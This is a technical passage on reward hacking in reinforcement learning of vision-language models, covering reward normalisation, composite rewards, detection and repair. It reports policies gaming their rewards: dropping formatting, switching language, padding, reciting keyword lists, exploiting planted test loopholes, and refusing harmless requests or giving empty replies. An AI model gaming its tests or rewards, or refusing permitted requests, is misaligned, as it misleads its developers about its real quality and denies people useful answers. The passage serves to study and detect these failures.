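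Rangapur and colleagues use the gate instead of a penalty for short outputs because they found that such a penalty can rank an empty output above half a page. They do not describe how, but the first rule suggests one way. Returning zero when there is no text to measure gives the worst result for a score but the best for a penalty. Suppose half a page earns 0.5 for its content and loses 0.6 for being short, for a total of −0.1. An empty page that receives no penalty scores 0 and ranks higher. A gate cannot cause this, because multiplying a positive score by a factor between 0 and 1 never makes it negative.

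Unfinished tables raise the same problem. When a long table runs into the length limit, the output ends without the tag that closes the table. A penalty for unclosed tables would discourage this, but a policy could also avoid the penalty by leaving out the table. OCRia-1's penalty therefore also applies if the output has far fewer table rows than the reference, so leaving out the table is penalized too.

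For any penalty, the list of constructed answers should include the easiest output that avoids it. For a penalty on excess bold type, that is a page with no bold type. Whether the policy learns to produce such pages depends on how much reward it loses from other terms by omitting bold type, which depends on how the terms are combined.

### How variance sets a term's influence

GRPO compares the rollouts for one page, so a term affects the update only to the extent that it differs between them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, made this precise. When GRPO adds several rewards and normalises the sum, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

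(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

for very large groups. Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ that of the sum, and Xᵢ the total covariance of reward i with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost alone decides which rollouts training reinforces.

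A term's influence on the reward depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so a term with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose a content term has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a formatting term has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their weighted standard deviations are 0.006 and 0.020, so the formatting term dominates even though its weight is a third of the content term's. A formatting term also dominated in the OCRia-1 run whose table scores got worse.

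Ichihara and colleagues observed the consequences in machine translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. When they trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, it stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English sentences scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

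A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Uncorrelated rewards then all correlate equally with the advantage. The next table shows results for English to Chinese, where the same problem arose. Ichihara and colleagues also tried repairing the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in another language. The last column is each version's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Outputs not in Chinese | Win rate |
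|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, repaired reward | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO, repaired reward | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Repairing the reward helped about as much as changing the normalisation. Scoring an untranslated English sentence before training would have exposed the flaw, because the sentence would have received a high readability score. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, did not help. With the original reward, 70.7 per cent of the outputs were not in Chinese, because the term that varies most still dominates the sum.

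Other researchers have also found it useful to normalise each reward separately. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also rescales the advantages over the whole batch, and reports better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) applies separate normalisation to images, and argues that an early rise in the format reward otherwise obscures the accuracy reward. But once every rollout in a group earns the full format reward, GRPO already cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward, so the benefit must come from groups in which the format reward still varies.

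### Why separate normalisation failed for OCRia-1

Ichihara and colleagues used two graded rewards at a time, except in a simulation with three, and they say they have not tested real-world tasks with three or more objectives. OCRia-1's reward has twelve penalties, which are zero unless something is wrong. Normalising a penalty that is rarely triggered makes it very large when it is.

Suppose just one of OCRia-1's twelve rollouts for a page triggers a penalty. After normalisation, that rollout gets −3.3 on the penalty term and the others get +0.3 each, whether the raw penalty was 0.01 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. If half the rollouts do well on a quality term and half do badly, that term gives them only +1 and −1, so the penalty outweighs the quality it was meant to protect.

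This is how OCRia-1's policy learned to drop its formatting marks. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from marking everything, but training pushed it to the opposite extreme.

The developers have tried their revised scheme only on stored rollouts. It leaves the penalties out of the normalisation, caps the normalised scores, and blends the result with the ordinary advantage. Rangapur and colleagues cite *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) in support. That paper also normalises terms before combining them, but it replaces fixed weights with thresholds that a developer sets for each behaviour.

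### Reweighting by variance

OCRia-1 was trained with hand-tuned weights and a simpler safeguard. Its thirty-four terms form sixteen groups, which the developers call panels, and each panel has a weight. The trainer keeps a running average S of each panel's standard deviation within the rollouts for a page. After 15 steps it begins to multiply the panel's weight by

min(1, max(0.3, S / 0.05))

A panel with S at 0.05 or above keeps its full weight. At 0.03 it keeps 60 per cent, and at 0.015 or below it keeps 30 per cent. The idea is that little more can be learned from a panel once its rollouts barely differ, and any remaining variation may be noise.

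This reweighting works in the opposite direction from MO-GRPO, which amplifies terms that vary little. The formula never cuts a panel's weight for varying too much, so it cannot by itself stop a volatile formatting term from dominating. Rangapur and colleagues say that the reweighting helps rarer page elements contribute, but the formula as printed can do the reverse, because it averages the standard deviation over all pages in a step. A panel for a rare element therefore has a low average and loses weight. The developers can exempt a panel if they notice that its low variance means the model is stuck.

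The weights must also add up to one, so splitting one goal into two panels lowers every other panel's share. Giving formulas their own panel cut the formula term's effective weight to a quarter.

### One score or many terms

So much machinery raises the question of whether a simpler reward would do. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, went from a complex reward to a simple one. They trained a model with four billion parameters to locate an object in three attempts. The model draws a box, sees it on the image, and corrects it twice. Their first reward had six terms and fifteen adjustable parameters. The terms covered improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, getting worse and failing to move. Training was unstable, so they replaced this reward with

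R = IoU of the last box + 0.1 × share of attempts with a readable box

and training became stable. They report that the six terms had partly cancelled each other and produced noisy gradients.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains how cancellation can do this. Suppose one term gives four rollouts 0.20, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.81, and another gives them 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The sums are 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, even though the 0.01 differences may be noise. If each term is normalised before they are added, the two nearly cancel, and no rollout gets an advantage larger than 0.03 in either direction. Separate normalisation might have stabilised the six-part reward, but Tripathy and Krishnan do not report trying it.

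Constructed answers reveal weaknesses in both rewards. If the six-part reward gave credit for improvement between attempts, a policy could score higher by starting with a bad box and correcting it than by being right from the start. Under the simple reward, a policy that repeats its first box three times scores the same as one that checks the box and finds it correct. Training was stable, but the share of correct boxes fell from 79.4 per cent on the first attempt to 73.9 per cent on the last.

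This is weak evidence against composite rewards in general. Tripathy and Krishnan trained on 2,400 examples and reported no scores for the six-part reward. They also cite VLM-R1 as showing that plain IoU beats hand-designed composites, but the VLM-R1 report contains no such comparison. In that report, Shen and colleagues found that plain IoU was enough for locating one object, but that object detection needed the added length factor to stop the policy from exploiting mAP.

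Composite rewards do slightly better in experiments that remove terms one at a time. *SurgQ-VLM* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos of surgery, reports that accuracy fell by about 1.9 points whichever term was missing. Oddly, removing a term with a weight of 0.05 hurt as much as removing one with a weight of 0.3, so the full run may just have been a lucky one. In *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (2025), the larger model scored 80.7 with a two-term reward and 81.4 with a five-term reward. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap, with an overlap score of 70.3 for plain localisation rewards and about 74 for two richer versions, but those versions also changed the prompts.

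The task probably matters more than the number of terms. When the answer is a single box, IoU falls if the box is too large, too small or in the wrong place, so it penalises most errors. A page transcription can contain many more kinds of error, and no single formula in use penalises them all in proportion to their harm. But OCRia-1's high benchmark scores are weak evidence that it needed thirty-four terms, since Rangapur and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to the training data.

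Some repairs avoid adding another competing term. The length gate multiplies existing scores, and Liu and colleagues count an easy reward only when a hard one reaches a threshold. They found that a policy often optimises the easy reward whatever the weights, and that this condition improved performance on the prioritised goal more than a larger weight did. A transcription reward could likewise give credit for formatting only when the text is mostly right. It makes sense to start with the simplest reward that ranks the constructed answers correctly, and to add a term or a condition only when it ranks an answer wrongly.

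## Detecting exploitation during and after training

Constructed answers reveal only the exploits that somebody thought of, so developers also have to watch the training run. They cannot tell from the reward curve whether training is going well, because the curve also rises when the policy has found a flaw in the reward, as in the robot experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues.

A flat reward curve is just as hard to interpret, because the model may still be improving. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to find points in coordinate plots. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on denser held-out plots kept improving until step 75.

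### What to log beside the reward

The most useful addition is a score that plays no part in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) turns this into a warning sign. Let Ĵ be the policy's average reward and J its independent score. The sign of over-optimisation is a step at which

Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

Both scores are noisy, so a fall in J that lasts over several checkpoints is stronger evidence of exploitation than a single dip. This sign does not reveal exploits that the policy already had before training, or those that raise the reward without lowering quality, such as copying the indentation of the reference tables. The paper recommends reporting both scores separately because the difference Ĵ − J depends on their scales. Infinity-Parser's reward goes up to 3 and a pass rate only up to 1, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number.

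The independent score should also miss different errors than the reward does. For example, a team that trains on edit distance can log the share of unit tests passed, and vice versa.

Output length is easy to log, and it revealed the surplus boxes in VLM-R1. For page transcription, the ratio of output length to reference length is more informative than raw length, because it also shows when the policy starts leaving text out. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to answer questions about charts, rewarded longer reasoning, and some models padded theirs with line breaks and repeated text. This usually happened early in training, and it could make the policy collapse and never recover.

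Repetition should be measured separately from length, since a long output may come from a long page. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) scores repeated runs of words from 0 to 1. In its experiments on reasoning in text, the reward rose quickly while repetition increased and accuracy fell. A simple measure is the share of four-word runs that have already occurred in the output. A page of 303 different words has 300 such runs and scores 0. If the output contains that page twice, it has 603 runs, 300 of them repeats, and scores 0.50. Some repetition in tables is legitimate, so the reference's score should be subtracted from the output's.

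None of these numbers would reveal an exploit that keeps the length normal and repeats nothing. Someone has to read outputs next to their images, starting with those that earn the most reward. The sample can be small. If 5 per cent of the high-reward outputs share an exploit, a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. For the captioning model that ended 46.4 per cent of its captions in fragments, a random sample of five would contain at least one such caption 96 per cent of the time.

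A language model can help choose which transcripts people review. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could spot reward hacking in 5,021 transcripts from text and coding tasks. The best model gave a random hacked transcript a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 96.2 per cent of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the clean transcripts. The four strongest models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts involving tools.

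Even a low rate of false alarms matters when hacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, a detector that catches them all and wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of the others produces about 35 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the rollouts it flags are hacks. Such a detector is good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for measuring how common hacking is. The transcripts contained no images, so it is unknown how well such detectors would recognise a misread page.

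### Checking whether the policy uses the image

A rising benchmark score does not show that a model perceives better. Ye and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, then repeated the training with a grey rectangle in place of every image. They tested both versions with the real images. Before training, the model answered 17.5 per cent of questions correctly. Normal training added 23.8 percentage points, and training on grey rectangles added 12.5, about half as much. With a seven-billion-parameter model, training on grey rectangles produced 78 per cent of the gain from normal training.

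When the test images were also removed, the gains of the models trained without images almost vanished, which shows that these models still used images. They had improved without learning anything from the training images. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that training on physics problems with every image masked raised accuracy on tests with images. Their further controls suggested that the gains came from clues in the wording and regularities in the data.

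In longer runs, benchmark accuracy rose while perception got worse, a decline that a team logging only the benchmark would have missed. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps with real images and adjusted its vision encoder too. Accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5 per cent to 43.6 and 45.3 per cent in two runs. On a separate test, the model had to read the coordinates of a named point in two versions of a plot and get both right. Its score on this test fell from 45.5 per cent before training to 40.7 and 41.3 per cent.

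Training a page transcription policy on blank images could teach it the formatting conventions of the reference transcriptions but not how to read. Its score gain would therefore roughly indicate how much of the gain from training on real pages comes from learning these conventions. Neither study tried this.

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) used a check that takes fewer resources and works during training. Xu trained a model to answer questions about videos, shuffled the frames of held-out videos, and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. This share was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the first 16 steps, rose sharply by about step 24, and settled near 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. A team that evaluated its model every 50 steps would have missed the change. The sudden rise is more informative than the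 level, because some answers do not depend on the order of events and should stay the same after shuffling.

### Counting the failures that earn reward

These checks reveal that something has gone wrong, but not how many outputs are affected or whether the reward favoured them. In 2026, researchers measured both by training Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of their questions concerned safety. The model saw an image and a request, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. They compared three rewards:

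- The outcome-only reward depends on whether the request is dangerous and whether the reply contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".
- The answer-aware reward adds credit for words that the reply shares with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also checks the reply against the content of the image.

The researchers deliberately made the outcome-only reward weight dangerous requests twice as heavily as harmless ones. Refusing a dangerous request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless one earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. The training set had 234 dangerous and 415 harmless requests. A policy that refuses everything would average (234 × 3 − 415 × 1.5) / 649 = 0.12, and one that answers everything would average −0.12. Always refusing therefore scores higher than always answering, although almost two thirds of the requests are harmless. Any reply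 to a harmless request that avoids the refusal phrases earns the full 1.5 points, whatever it says. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, which further favors short, empty replies.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled a reply as hacking if, for example, the reply ignored the question, refused unnecessarily or became a template response. In a separate comparison, it scored replies from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. The next table shows invented results for ten requests.

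| Request | Did the training reward rise? | Judge's score before | Judge's score after | Hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | 9 | no |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 8 | no |
| 3 | yes | 7 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 6 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | yes | 7 | 8 | no |
| 6 | yes | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 7 | no | 6 | 7 | no |
| 8 | no | 8 | 7 | no |
| 9 | no | 5 | 9 | no |
| 10 | no | 6 | 4 | yes |

The reward hacking rate is the share of all replies that are labelled as hacking, here 4 of 10, or 40 per cent. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only over requests where the new reply earns more training reward than the old one. Here that is 3 of 6, or 50 per cent.

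The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score. Here the changes add up to +3, so the gap is +0.3. A positive gap means improvement. Despite its name, the gap is calculated without the training reward. The average can rise even when many scores fall, so the researchers also report the share of replies whose score fell, which is 40 per cent here.

They argue that a newly rewarded failure rate above the hacking rate shows that training creates new failures instead of inheriting old ones, but it shows only that failures are concentrated where the reward rose. In the invented results, request 6 counts as a newly rewarded failure even though the old reply scored just as badly. To show that the failures are new, one would also have to label the old replies.

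The hacking rates on safety questions were as follows, in per cent, without borderline requests.

| Model size | Outcome only | Answer-aware | With image evidence checked by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, and checking the answer helped at every size. But training with the outcome-only reward lowered the average score at every size, and even the largest model's replies scored worse than before training on 54.9 per cent of requests. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose, though 26.4 per cent of the largest model's replies still got worse. Some of these losses may be noise, since a judge will often score one of two equally good replies slightly lower.

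These rates are weak evidence about page transcription. Most of the hacking they include is needless refusals or empty replies, both of which the reward encouraged. The judge is a model from the same family as the policies, and the researchers did not check it against large-scale human annotation.

### Keywords or a judge for the image evidence

The keyword version of the evidence-aware reward compares each reply with a list of things visible in the image. It gives credit for mentioning them and subtracts a penalty for the share of content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The policy can exploit this by reciting the list, which earns the credit and avoids the penalty.

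Suppose a reply has 20 content words, of which none are on the list and six count as unsupported. The policy then appends all 19 items on an average list, each a single word. The evidence credit adds 0.75 to the reward. The unsupported share falls from 6/20 to 6/39, which adds another 0.23, and the extra words subtract 0.19. The reward rises by 0.79 although the reply is no more helpful.

Adding the keyword check raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The test set has 320 requests, so 2.2 points is about seven replies. Each difference could easily be due to chance, but since the rate rose at all four sizes, the check plausibly makes hacking slightly worse.

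On questions about charts, the researchers instead used a vision-language judge to rate whether the reply's claims were grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker, so either could explain the difference. The researchers also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the judge in the reward and to grade the results, so the policy may have learned to write replies that this model rates highly. Running both checkers on the same chart questions, with a different model or people grading the results, would show whether the checker made the difference.

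### Which algorithm resists a bad reward

The researchers also compared GRPO with two other algorithms. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide the difference by the standard deviation. DAPO modifies GRPO in several ways, including how it weights long and short outputs. GRPO resisted hacking best, RLOO remained vulnerable, and DAPO resisted it much better at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion.

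This ranking is based on an extreme reward that depends only on the reply, not on the request or the image. One exact sentence of apology and refusal earns 5 points, any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot" earns 1, and all other replies earn −1. Replies longer than 15 words lose additional points.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of its resistance. Suppose one of eight rollouts contains the exact sentence and the others score −1. RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it 2.65. In another group, one rollout scores −1 and seven slightly longer ones score −1.5. RLOO gives the best rollout an advantage of 0.5, a twelfth of what it gave the exact sentence, while GRPO again gives 2.65. The same division enlarges small reward differences caused by spacing and markup, so GRPO may be more vulnerable than RLOO when the flaw in a reward is small and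 consistent.

With a reward this bad, resisting hacking also means failing to maximise the reward, so an algorithm that learned more slowly would look more robust. The RLOO runs also differed in counting the KL penalty as part of the reward. The result is therefore a weak reason to choose an algorithm for a reward that mostly works.

### Probing a model before it starts to hack

Length, repetition and independent scores reveal an exploit only once the policy uses it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for earlier signs. They trained language models to write programs, using as the reward a test suite with three planted loopholes. One loophole let programs pass by using an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. To check which programs worked, they used a complete test suite that was kept out of the main training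 run.

At each checkpoint, the model received a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. It was asked whether each program solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how the program passed them. Two other models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

The warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current rate of hacking showed. Checkpoints with a high score that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time reached 37 per cent 20 steps later, compared with 25 per cent for checkpoints with a low score that already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

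A related approach is to monitor the model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests this on text models, but those models learned to hack by imitating examples, not by maximising a reward.

Nobody has shown that such warnings work for perception. Beigi and colleagues knew the loopholes in advance, and their probes were programs that exploited those loopholes, so the method may miss an unexpected exploit. A model that only transcribes pages may also be unable to answer questions about its scoring. It can learn a habit such as extra indentation because the habit earns reward, without understanding why.

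### Stopping, repairing or starting again

A team that finds an exploit can stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. This requires no further training and preserves the real progress made by then. It works best when an independent score has a clear peak, as in the medical experiment where the policy trained with a weak judge was best at step 200. But the exploit may have started before the peak, and choosing the best of many checkpoints on one benchmark inflates the score on that benchmark, so the team needs a second one to report the result.

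Repairing the reward and continuing training avoids wasting the computation already used, and it works better early. Xu added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, then trained for 50 more steps. The share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60 when this training began before the share's sudden rise, but stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88 when it began after the share had levelled off.

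These figures call for caution because the penalty uses the same shuffling as the measurement. A correct, well-formatted answer that survives shuffling earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, less than the 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The policy could therefore lower the share by becoming less accurate. In a run with the penalty from the start, accuracy settled at 61 per cent, compared with 82 per cent without it. Xu interprets the difference as the amount by which the shortcut had inflated accuracy in the run without the penalty.

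Early repair matters in GRPO because a repaired reward can train the policy out of a habit only if some rollouts in a group lack it. When half of all rollouts have the habit, 99 per cent of groups of eight contain rollouts with and without it, but this share falls to 8 per cent when 99 per cent of rollouts have the habit.

Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked 40 per cent of the time and switched it to the complete tests. The hacking rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the warning score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. When they closed only two of the three loopholes, the model switched to exploiting the third. A policy that has learned to exploit a reward may therefore find the next flaw quickly.

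Retraining from the SFT checkpoint with a corrected reward removes whatever the policy learned from the flawed one. This takes a full run, but it is often practical, since reinforcement learning for olmOCR 2 used only 2,186 synthetic pages per run. Because the two runs differ only in the reward, comparing them isolates the effect of changing it. Retraining does not help if the fine-tuned model already showed the behavior, so the team should check for that first and correct the supervised data if necessary. In either case, the team should add the exploit to the list of constructed answers that the next reward has to rank correctly.

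If a minor exploit is found early, it is reasonable to fix it and continue training. Once most outputs show the exploit, the evidence favours restarting training, although that evidence comes from video question answering and coding tasks.

### A checklist for published gains

Readers of a published result cannot inspect the training run, but they can ask four questions. The table applies them to two systems described above.

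| Question | VLM-R1, object detection | OCRia-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the metric also the reward? | yes, with a length factor added in training | largely, on ParseBench |
| Is there an independent benchmark? | OVDEval | PulseBench-Tab |
| Did the developers read outputs? | yes, including the overlong ones | yes, including failed formulas |
| Did they vary the reward alone? | yes, three rewards on one model | no published comparison |

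If the metric was also the reward, a higher score shows that training optimised the metric, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much perception improved. PulseBench-Tab gives a safer estimate of OCRia-1's performance on tables, because the benchmark's metric was not part of the reward.

An independent benchmark should use different pages and scoring rules from those used in training, and readers should check which parts of the benchmark a paper reports. Rangapur and colleagues' main comparison averages the three of olmOCR-bench's eight categories that cover tables and formulas, and OCRia-1 leads with 90.5 against 90.2. Across all eight categories, OCRia-1 scores 84.6, which places it fourth against the other systems' published scores but first, by 0.3 points, in a comparison that relies mostly on the team's own runs. They explain these choices, but a lead that depends on them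 is too small to matter.

Researchers can show that somebody read the outputs just by printing a few failures beside their images or reporting a count of error types. Examples of successes alone are less useful, because a policy that exploits its reward also produces good outputs. The captions that ended in "with a" were often accurate up to that point.

The last question is whether the developers trained the same model on the same data with a different reward. Without such a run, a gain could come from better data, longer training or merging checkpoints. Two control runs strengthen the comparison. One replaces the images with blanks, as Ye and colleagues did. The other assigns rewards at random, because language models sometimes improve even with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical outputs with identical random rewards,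 and one gained more than the other. A new reward should therefore beat a random one from the same starting checkpoint before anyone credits it with the improvement.
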